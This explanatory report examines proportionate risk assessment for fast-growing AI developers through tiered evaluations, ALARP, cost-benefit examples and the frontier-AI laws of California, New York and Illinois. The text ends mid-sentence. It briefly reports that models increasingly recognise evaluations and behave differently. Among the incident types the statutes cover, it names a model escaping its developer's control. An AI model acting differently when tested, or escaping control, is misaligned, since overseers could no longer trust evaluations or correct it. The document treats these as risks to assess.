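# Proportionate ongoing risk assessment for fast-growing AI developers

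## What is proportionate risk assessment, and why is it hard for a fast-growing AI developer?

Risk assessment means identifying the harms an activity could cause, estimating how likely and severe they are, and judging whether they are acceptable. Airlines, nuclear operators and their regulators have done it for decades. For an AI developer, meaning a company or team that trains AI models, the activity is building a model and letting people use it. The possible harms range from giving bad advice to helping with a cyberattack.

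Proportionality is the principle that the burden of a measure should fit the risk it addresses. For AI, it implies that developers should not all do the same amount of assessment. The same rule will not suit both a dozen people training a small model to draft dentists' letters and a company whose chatbot a billion people use. But some developers grow much of the way from the first size to the second in two or three years, so an amount of assessment that fits a company now may be far too little a year later.

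### The steps, on one example

Industries manage risk in broadly similar ways, though they use different terms. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from five steps that Raz and Hillson found in most industries in a 2005 review: planning, identification, analysis, treatment and monitoring. Planning includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. If comparing the risk with that level is a separate step, the cycle is to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, then repeat.

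A developer about to release a chatbot that can also write code first identifies what could go wrong. It reviews the catalogues of known risks that researchers have published, and Campos and colleagues would let it leave out a risk only where scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply. It also does open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm without a fixed list of harms to look for. If testers find that the chatbot will help a criminal group search a company's software for security holes, the developer then writes out the steps that lead from there to damage: the group finds a hole, writes a program to exploit it, gets the program past the victim's defences and demands a ransom.

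Analysis means estimating how likely that path is and how severe the harm would be. Some of this can be measured, for example by giving the model hacking tasks and counting how many it solves, and some requires judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which task a model would have to complete before it raised a cybercrime group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. In a hypothetical case, the panel's answers might imply a 4% chance per year of an attack costing $50 million. For some real risks, the uncertainty is too large for such an estimate to be useful.

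Next the company compares the estimate with its risk tolerance, the level of risk it has committed not to exceed. If the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of damage on that scale, the chatbot fails. Tolerance depends on both likelihood and severity. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% respectively might both be too high. Who should set the tolerance is a political question. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets it for aircraft, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly stated a tolerance of this kind, so outsiders had to guess at it from the safeguards each company chose.

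Treatment is any measure that reduces the risk. The company might add a filter that blocks requests for attack code. If the risk falls in proportion to the attempts blocked, the filter has to stop three attempts in four to reduce the risk from 4% to 1%. (The fall probably won't be proportional, because a blocked attacker can rephrase the request.) Campos and colleagues generalize this by setting a threshold for a risk indicator, such as the score on the hacking test. Once the model crosses it, the developer must show that its safeguards meet a threshold too. Any two of the tolerance, the indicator threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer can vary only how capable its model becomes.

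Then the company repeats the exercise for the next version. If that version solves more of the hacking tasks and the panel's estimate rises to 10%, the old filter leaves a risk of 2.5%, and the company needs a filter that stops nine attempts in ten.

Large developers set out these commitments in a safety framework, a policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-known frameworks. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Samsung Electronics and start-ups such as Cohere and Inflection AI, agreed to publish theirs by February 2025. Campos and colleagues thought the early frameworks fell well short of practice elsewhere because they had no well-defined risk tolerance and no systematic way of identifying risks.

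### Why the result goes out of date

The chatbot in the example will have changed in more than one way a year after it is assessed, whereas a bridge inspector can expect to find much the same bridge after that time.

The developer updates the model, which makes old test scores obsolete, and also gives it new tools. A chatbot that can run the code it writes can cause harm without a person to copy the code out, run it and fix it. Such additions come quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) covers more than 20 major announcements from one day, 29 September, including agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that take on ongoing responsibilities. An assessment of ChatGPT as a program that answers questions would be of little use for judging those agents. Technical improvements can also change the risk. Campos and colleagues give the example of context length, the amount of text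 a model can take in at once. Risk models for biological weapons had concentrated on what a model learned in training, but a model with a long context can help with material that it first reads during the conversation.

The risk can also change while the model stays the same. The danger of a given ability depends on who has access to it and how well defended their targets are, so Caputo and colleagues want assessments to cover users and their surroundings as well as test scores. For example, the same coding chatbot needs different risk estimates when it is sold to university students and when it is sold to a power company.

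Finally, a developer may use a model internally for weeks before releasing it, perhaps giving it access to the company's code and computers. An assessment scheduled for launch day comes too late to prevent problems during that period. Caputo and colleagues propose assessing risk before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, based on estimates of what the model will be able to do, and then reassessing at set points until after deployment.

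Repeating the whole cycle at every change would be a great deal of work, even for a rich company. Campos and colleagues partly address this by proposing that developers do most of the work early. A developer can set its tolerance, model the paths to harm and fix the thresholds before the final model exists, leaving only indicator measurement and open-ended red teaming for the busy period around release. But open-ended red teaming is meant to find what the earlier modelling missed, and when it does, as with context length, some of that modelling has to be redone.

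### Two styles of assessment

Continuous monitoring means frequent, largely automated checks of chosen indicators, with an alert when one crosses a set level. For the coding chatbot, the company might run the hacking test on every new version, track the share of harmful requests that get past the filter, and count the accounts it closes for misuse each week. Once built, these checks are easy to repeat and can keep up with the product, which matters more as models act on their own. Anthropic has warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with autonomous systems, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. However, monitoring covers only what somebody thought to measure.

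A compliance-style review is a scheduled, documented examination of a developer against written requirements, often by an outside auditor. An auditor reviewing the coding chatbot's maker would read its safety framework, check that the company ran the tests it had promised, and ask who had the authority to delay the release. Much of the review's value comes from the auditor's independence. Campos and colleagues want every developer to have an audit function that is free from peer pressure and can challenge management's decisions, though theirs sits inside the company. A review takes up staff time on both sides and describes the developer as it was during the examination. Campos and colleagues' framework includes both styles, with indicators for daily use and auditors to question them, so the practical dispute is mostly over how much of each a developer needs.

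### Size, reach, growth and hazard

"Big" is a poor guide to the answer, because it runs several things together.

A developer's size means its staff, revenue and computing power. One common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some statutes use the figure of 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred million billion billion operations. Larger developers warrant more scrutiny partly because they can train more capable models and partly because they can afford the scrutiny.

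Reach is how many people and organisations a developer's models affect, directly or through other companies' products. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will be rare at a small start-up but will occur daily at a company with a billion users. Growth is how fast size or reach is changing. It matters separately because it determines how long an assessment stays accurate, so two developers with the same revenue today may need different assessment schedules if one had a tenth of that revenue a year ago.

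Hazard is separate from all of these. It is the harm that a model's abilities make possible, regardless of who built the model or how many people use it. A dozen people could release a model that gives real help with a cyberattack, while a very large company could run one that only sorts photographs. Tests of a model's abilities are the usual way to gauge hazard, but Caputo and colleagues caution that they set only a lower bound, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

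Size, reach and hazard tend to rise together, which is why people treat them as one thing, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's computing power went to recommender systems, which pick posts and advertisements. These systems have vast reach, but they don't raise concerns about hazards such as writing malware.

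### How far apart developers are

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In July, it reported more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. Anthropic reaches people more through other companies. Franzen found in its prospectus over 1,900 customers that had each brought in at least $1 million in the preceding twelve months.

Figures for small developers are much harder to find, since private companies rarely publish their accounts. Fortune's *Her school blocked ChatGPT* (2026) describes an AI start-up with 1,000 users, run by a 17-year-old high school student. That is about a millionth of OpenAI's audience, and the company may well build on somebody else's model instead of training its own. But not all AI work outside the largest developers is this small. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used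 less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Smaller developers of language models probably account for some of the rest, along with work in fields such as biology and robotics.

A company's size depends on which measure is used. Run rate projects a full year's revenue from sales over a shorter period, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) imply that its actual revenue for the twelve months to the end of September was only around $35 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, gives $16.8 billion for the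 last three of those months, almost half the total. The two measures would agree for a company with flat sales.

The table compares some of these quantities with their earlier values. The starting figure for ChatGPT is calculated from the 350% rise reported in 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. Computing power is measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

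| Measure | Earlier | Later | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff | 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 5.6 times in 21 months | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, half-year revenue | $1.16bn (first half of 2025) | $16.3bn (first half of 2026) | 14 times in a year | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, run rate | $4bn (July 2025) | $81bn (October 2026) | 20 times in 15 months | Fortune, EconoTimes |
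| ChatGPT, weekly users | about 200 million (mid-2024) | 900 million (early 2026) | 4.5 times in 18 months | 9to5Mac |
| OpenAI, computing power | 100,000 chips (end of 2023) | 1.7 million chips (end of 2025) | 17 times in two years | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI calls Anthropic's tenfold growth in 2025 the fastest on record for a company of its size, and most developers will never grow that fast. Still, the rows for staff and revenue point to a difficulty that slower-growing developers would share. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, so the business grew much faster than the number of people available to check it. Headcount is only a rough measure of the capacity to assess risk, since most employees do other work and software can do some of the checking.

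Annual assessments can also be too infrequent for a fast-growing company. Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of $9 billion and reached $30 billion by the end of March. An auditor who examined the company in January and planned to return the following January would have missed a ninefold increase by the end of October.

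## When is an assessment worth its burden?

More frequent assessments would have caught Anthropic's growth, but each one takes money and staff time and may delay a release, so somebody has to decide which are worth requiring. EU law has a general test for such decisions, and British safety law has a stricter rule that grew out of a coal-mining case. Neither produces a number. Decision theory offers a way to calculate one, but the people using it have to guess the inputs.

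### The three-part test in EU law

EU regulators must act proportionately, which means that whatever they require must be suitable, necessary and balanced. In August 2025, the EU's AI Act began to require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic (roughly, large-scale) risks. The European Commission's AI Office then held workshops on what "suitable", "necessary" and "balanced" should mean for these evaluations. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Science*, sets out the results. Its two lead authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. The paper uses "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which is one part of a risk assessment.

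Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation suitable if it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness, measured by how much it reveals about the risk. They want it to be realistic, so a hacking test should include the incomplete information and unusual system settings that a real attacker faces. It should also be sensitive enough to register a change in the model's performance, and a test that every model already passes falls short on this. Finally, it should be specific to the risk and follow the rules of sound measurement. An evaluation can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree, and nobody has set the minimum.

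An evaluation is necessary, in the sense used here, if no other evaluation gives at least as much information for less burden. Burden includes the computing power and people's time needed to build and run the evaluation. It also includes intrusiveness, for example when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt the service. An evaluation is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

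Mougan and colleagues plot the burden of evaluations against their effectiveness. Each method is a curve, because evaluators can usually learn more from a method by accepting more burden, for example by running more tasks. Each point on a curve is one evaluation. The outer edge of all the curves is the Pareto frontier, the set of evaluations for which no alternative is as effective with less burden.

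Suppose one test costs $100,000 and catches 60% of dangerous models. A $1 million test that catches 55% lies inside the frontier and fails the necessity step, because the first test catches more for less money. A $3 million test that catches 80% lies on the frontier, as does the $100,000 test. Both are "necessary" in the legal sense, so choosing between them requires balancing the extra detection against the extra cost.

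Deciding whether an assessment is worth its burden starts with the latest estimate of the model's risk and how confident people are in it. Where no estimate exists, Mougan and colleagues suggest using early indicators such as the training data and the number of potential users. They would also weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity, and consider how far the developer caused its own constraints. For example, a lack of time would presumably count for little if the company had left only two days for testing before an announced launch.

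They suggest that evaluators work in tiers, starting with tests that take little effort, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails even a simplified task, evaluators can stop, because it is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If it does well, or the result is unclear, they move on to realistic tasks with more time and better tools, until they are confident enough in their estimate. The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, gives evaluators a reason to keep testing while they remain unsure.

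### Three ways to test for hacking ability

In the *Science* paper, Mougan and colleagues work through the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown security holes in open-source software. They compare three published methods, all of which have the model attempt such tasks in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the cheapest to run. It shows the model the section of code where the test's designers planted a flaw. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but failure is informative. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and covers more stages of an attack, so its scores are less likely to bunch at the top or bottom. But it requires evaluators to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results more statistically reliable, but it appears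 to cost the most to run.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method forms part of the frontier, since each reaches some level of effectiveness that the others can't match with less burden. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval by default and ask for BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk.

This is a sensible ordering, but it rests on descriptions of the three methods, without prices or catch rates, so nobody could plot the frontier from it. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the case is simplified. They list two unsolved problems, which are how to set the minimum information a suitable evaluation must give and how to tell whether two evaluations are equally effective. The stopping rule also needs care. Caputo and colleagues warn that a model may have an ability it fails to show. This warning matters most for the cheap first tier, where wrongly concluding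 that the model lacks an ability ends the inquiry.

### The British rule

British safety law limits a company's grounds for not taking a precaution, whereas the EU test limits what a regulator can demand. Employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal settled what that means in 1949, in a case about whether the National Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. The owner must avert a risk unless it can show a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time and trouble of averting it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

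A company may have to take a precaution even if its cost exceeds its benefit. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has no formula for how much more the precaution can cost, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb: up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the rule to a chemical plant with a 25-year life. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 each year. Preventing the deaths is worth 20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25, or £6,684. Adding the injuries brings the benefit of eliminating the risk to £9,283. If that benefit is multiplied by a factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

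The rule also differs from the EU approach on company size. HSE cannot consider a company's size or finances when judging whether it has done enough, because it must offer "a level playing field", whereas Mougan and colleagues would weigh burden against the developer's capacity. The two positions are partly compatible, since HSE is judging precautions and Mougan and colleagues are judging tests. HSE also varies the depth of analysis it expects, but by risk, not company size. One could argue that a small developer owes the same safeguards as a large one but may do a cheaper assessment. That is harder to defend when an expensive assessment is the only way to find out whether the model needs safeguards.

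Critics think the British rule leads to waste. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing the test with plain proportionality, in almost the same wording that Nail's law firm had proposed. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) gives an example of the excess: guidance that sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources.

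The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had seen significant progress and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The nuclear industry has decades of accident data and still can't agree on how much caution is too much, so AI regulators should not expect the word "balanced" to settle many arguments.

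### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much a test improves a decision, minus the cost of the test. Even an accurate test has no value in this sense if people would do the same thing whatever the result. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) uses a similar calculation, information gained minus cost, but also subtracts any ethical harm the evaluation does. The example below leaves out that harm.

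In a hypothetical case, a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Safeguards costing $20 million would eliminate the harm. The developer can run a light test for $0.1 million, which catches 60% of dangerous models, or a heavy test for $3 million, which catches 80%. Both wrongly flag 5% of safe models. The developer applies the safeguards if the test flags the model and otherwise releases it without them.

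Suppose first that a dangerous model would do $500 million of harm. Without a test, the expected harm is 2% of that, or $10 million. The safeguards cost $20 million, so on cost alone the developer should skip them.

The light test flags 1.2% of models correctly (60% of 2%) and 4.9% wrongly (5% of 98%). The developer therefore pays for safeguards 6.1% of the time, at an average cost of $1.22 million. The test misses the remaining dangerous models, 0.8% of the total, which leaves an expected harm of $4 million. With the test's own cost, the total is $5.32 million, compared with $10 million without a test, so the test's net value is $4.68 million. The heavy test halves the remaining expected harm to $2 million but costs $2.9 million more to run, and its net value is $3.7 million.

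The table repeats the calculation for larger harms, with all amounts after the first column in millions of dollars.

| Harm if dangerous | Test | Cost of test | Safeguards after a flag | Expected harm missed | Total | Best option without a test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | Light | 0.1 | 1.22 | 4 | 5.32 | 10 (no safeguards) | 4.68 |
| $500m | Heavy | 3 | 1.30 | 2 | 6.30 | 10 (no safeguards) | 3.70 |
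| $2bn | Light | 0.1 | 1.22 | 16 | 17.32 | 20 (safeguards) | 2.68 |
| $2bn | Heavy | 3 | 1.30 | 8 | 12.30 | 20 (safeguards) | 7.70 |
| $5bn | Light | 0.1 | 1.22 | 40 | 41.32 | 20 (safeguards) | −21.32 |
| $5bn | Heavy | 3 | 1.30 | 20 | 24.30 | 20 (safeguards) | −4.30 |

At $2 billion, the expected harm of $40 million exceeds the cost of the safeguards, so a developer that can't test should apply them. A test is now useful because it may show that the safeguards are unnecessary, and the heavy test is better at this because it misses fewer dangerous models. At $5 billion, even a clean result from the heavy test leaves a 0.43% chance that the model is dangerous, or $21.4 million in expected harm, so the developer should apply the safeguards anyway. It then loses only the cost of the test. The larger losses in the table occur if it skips the safeguards after a clean result.

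The heavy test becomes worth more than the light one once the harm passes $745 million. Both are worth most at $1 billion, where the expected harm equals the cost of the safeguards and the decision is closest. If harm rises in line with the number of users, a developer whose harm starts at $500 million should switch to the heavy test once its user base has grown by about half, even though its model is the same.

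With the same numbers, testing would play a different role under the British rule. At $500 million, the safeguards cost twice the expected harm, which is not grossly disproportionate if the limit is three or ten times. The developer would have to adopt them from the start and would need a test to justify dropping them. A clean light test would raise the ratio of cost to expected harm to 4.7, enough to drop the safeguards if the limit is three. A clean heavy test would raise it to 9.3, so the developer would still have to keep them if the limit is ten.

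A heavier test is not always worth running, even after a lighter one has flagged a model. Suppose the harm is $500 million and the flag raises the chance of danger from 2% to about 20%. If the two tests make independent errors, a clean result on the heavy test lowers that chance to about 5%, or $24.5 million in expected harm. That is still more than the safeguards cost, so the developer should use them whatever the heavy test finds. But if the safeguards cost $60 million, a clean result would justify skipping them, and the heavy test would save about $25 million on average after its own cost. Whether to move up a tier therefore depends on what the developer would do with the result as well as on how worrying the first result was.

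### What if the probabilities are guesses?

The calculation is less exact than it looks. There is no record of past releases from which to estimate a 2% chance of danger, and the law doesn't supply a method. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that the Commission had presented no specific way of calculating risk, from its first impact assessment of the Act to its recent guidelines.

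HSE has the same difficulty with rare industrial accidents. According to its checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and HSE usually expects a company that argues a measure costs too much to show how the answer changes with the inputs. The next table varies the chance that the model is dangerous, dividing and multiplying the original 2% by three. It gives the net value of each test in millions of dollars.

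| Chance that the model is dangerous | $500m harm: light test | $500m harm: heavy test | $2bn harm: light test | $2bn harm: heavy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 0.8 | −1.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 2% | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 6% | 6.2 | 9.1 | No use | No use |

A guess of 2% could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which is not a large error for a guess of this kind. At $500 million, the heavy test is a waste of money if the chance is 0.67% and the better choice if it is 6%. At $2 billion, the two tests are almost equally good at 0.67%, and at 6% the developer should apply safeguards whatever the result of either test.

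The catch rates are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations for important release decisions, although test conditions differ from real use. Models are increasingly likely to recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. If the light test caught only 30% of dangerous models, its value at $500 million would fall to $1.8 million, and the heavy test would be better as long as it still caught 80%.

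The calculation is still useful despite these errors. The light test is cheap enough to be worth running in five of the six cases in the second table, so a regulator could require it without settling the probability. Whether the heavy test is worth running does depend on the guessed probability, and the calculation at least shows people that this is the number they disagree about. But it would be a mistake to let a developer refuse the heavy test on the basis of its own 0.67% figure.

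### When other people bear the harm

So far the calculation has assumed that the developer pays for all the harm, including harm to a hospital or a bank. Suppose instead that the developer expects to bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. It would then expect a $2 billion disaster to cost it $200 million. The light test is worth $1.1 million to the developer, and the heavy test would lose it $1.1 million, so it runs the light test. The total expected cost to everyone is then $17.3 million, when it could have been $12.3 million.

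The gap is wider if the harm is $5 billion. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm counts only $500 million, so it runs the light test. If the result is clean, it releases the model without safeguards and can truthfully describe it as tested. That leaves $40 million of expected harm, all of which $20 million of safeguards would have removed.

HSE tells companies to count every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community as a benefit, but only their own spending as a cost. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, though it would still have to check the calculations.

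A test can have a positive total net value and still leave some people worse off. At $2 billion, the heavy test has a net value of $7.7 million compared with applying the safeguards to every model. The developer saves $15.7 million on average after paying for the test, but outsiders face $8 million of harm that the safeguards would have prevented. They might reasonably ask why the developer's saving should count as a benefit of risk assessment. This conflict disappears at $500 million, because the developer would have skipped the safeguards without a test, and both tests reduce the harm to outsiders.

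### Do fixed costs fall hardest on small firms?

A $3 million test costs a small developer about as much as a large one. It would take 30% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $10 million a year, and about 0.02% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Part of the cost of an audit is similarly fixed. There is little direct evidence on how such costs affect AI developers, but economists have studied the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that came into force in May 2018 and has no minimum size threshold.

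*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) used data from 2011 to 2020 on 276,638 patent-holding companies outside the EU. It compared companies in industries that sold more to EU consumers with companies in less exposed industries, before and after enforcement of the GDPR began. Among the more exposed technology companies, profits fell by 2.1% and sales did not change, which suggests that compliance costs reduced profits, not lost customers. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019.

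Frey and Presidente's evidence on company size is weaker. When they divided companies by number of employees, profits fell by about two percentage points more for small companies than for large ones. When they divided them by assets, the fall was significant only for small companies, and when they divided them by sales, there was no difference. The database also contains too few small companies. Frey and Presidente ask readers to treat these results with caution, although they say in their abstract, without qualification, that smaller companies bore the main burden. An earlier version, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8% fall in profits across all industries and nearly double that for small technology companies. The published version no longer reports the 8% fall, and its average effect across all industries is not distinguishable from zero.

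Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the law affected competition. For *Privacy & market concentration*, they scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times in 2018 and recorded which outside technology vendors each one used, for example to sell advertising or count visitors. One week after enforcement began, the average site used 15% fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, particularly Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%.

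Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year, but concentration was still 6.3% higher in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Johnson and colleagues trust their short-run results most because they had no unaffected websites for comparison and only one scan from before the deadline. A suggested explanation is that websites preferred large vendors partly because they seemed legally safer. If business customers choose AI developers in the same way, small developers exempted from assessment might lose sales because they would have no assessment to show.

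Estimates of the total cost vary widely. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared EU companies with similar US ones. Its latest version found that the EU privacy law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data, but total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6% because data is a small part of what companies spend on production. Computing's *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry* reported from an earlier version that data costs rose less for large companies that relied more on computing than on data.

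A presentation by Jiménez Hernández cites industry surveys that put compliance costs at about €1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and over €70 million for large organisations. Large organisations pay at least 41 times as much, but one with much more than 41 times the revenue of a smaller company may still spend a smaller share of its revenue on compliance.

Johnson (2024) reviewed five years of research and concluded that the GDPR had reduced profits and venture funding, made some companies leave the market sooner and slowed the arrival of new ones. Most of this work measures harm to companies and leaves out what people gained in privacy, so it can't show that the law was disproportionate. It is still a fair reason to give small developers a cheap first tier of testing. The case for letting them stop there is much weaker if that testing finds signs of risk.

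A dozen people might have a model with a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. If a regulator exempts them because they can't afford the heavy test or the safeguards, the expected harm is $40 million. A government that paid for the heavy test, and for safeguards whenever the test flagged the model, would spend $4.3 million on average and reduce the expected harm to $8 million.

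## Which measure of size should decide a developer's duties?

Before a government can exempt small developers, or pay for their tests, it has to decide which developers are small. California, New York and Illinois look first at training compute and then at revenue. Both are easy to write into a law, but neither measures danger, and the compute test misses many models. Anthropic's revenue was around $35 billion in the year to September 2026, yet most of the models it released in 2026 used too little training compute to count as frontier models under the three laws.

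### What the three states require

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates', in the preceding calendar year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

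The table compares the main duties. The California column follows *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill. The rest comes from two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* and, for Illinois, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
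|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties a year later |
| **Every frontier developer** | | | |
| Report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Much the same | Similar report |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
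| **Large frontier developers only** | | | |
| Publish a safety framework | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Summarise risk assessments with each release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the state and pay a fee | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later |
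| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

Duties differ widely between the tiers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must tell the public which languages its new model supports, but neither California nor New York requires it to disclose whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. A developer with more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. In both states, it must also send the regulator, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

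SB 53 sets no standard for a good assessment, even in the upper tier, so each developer decides what one is. The law requires only that companies explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

Illinois also requires an outside audit. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and examines the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The audit report must explain any deviations and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. But the developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework, so an auditor could presumably find it fully compliant even if those thresholds are too lax.

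### How the lines moved

The revenue threshold is newer than the compute threshold. California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and legislators later added a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

SB 53 switched from cost to revenue as the measure of a developer's size. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million, required independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. To meet opponents' objections, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition. The state's technology department must instead recommend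 changes to it every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

The effect of the higher revenue threshold depends on how fast a developer grows. A developer whose revenue grew 14-fold in a year, as Anthropic's did, would go from $100 million to $500 million in about seven months, though a test based on annual revenue would add a further delay. A developer whose revenue levelled off at $300 million would stay in the lower tier permanently.

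New York's first version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, including over $5 million on one frontier model. Hochul had agreed with legislators to amend it, and the version signed in March 2026 uses California's revenue test instead. According to Cooley, the amendments also removed a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because of the switch to revenue, a developer that has spent $150 million on compute but has few customers is exempt from nearly all the duties that involve assessing risk.

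Illinois took the opposite approach to audits in July 2026, and California may follow. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Legislators introduced several bills in December, including AB 1. In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

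### Lines elsewhere

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American one. A general-purpose model above the threshold counts as posing systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. A start-up with no sales could therefore have to evaluate its model in Europe, while a much richer company with a model of the same size has no obligations in California.

SB 27, another of California's December bills, measures size mainly by research spending. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it applies to a "very large frontier developer", one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. The bill's duties are much heavier than SB 53's. For example, it would limit the share of its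 computing power that a developer could use for frontier research.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of size:

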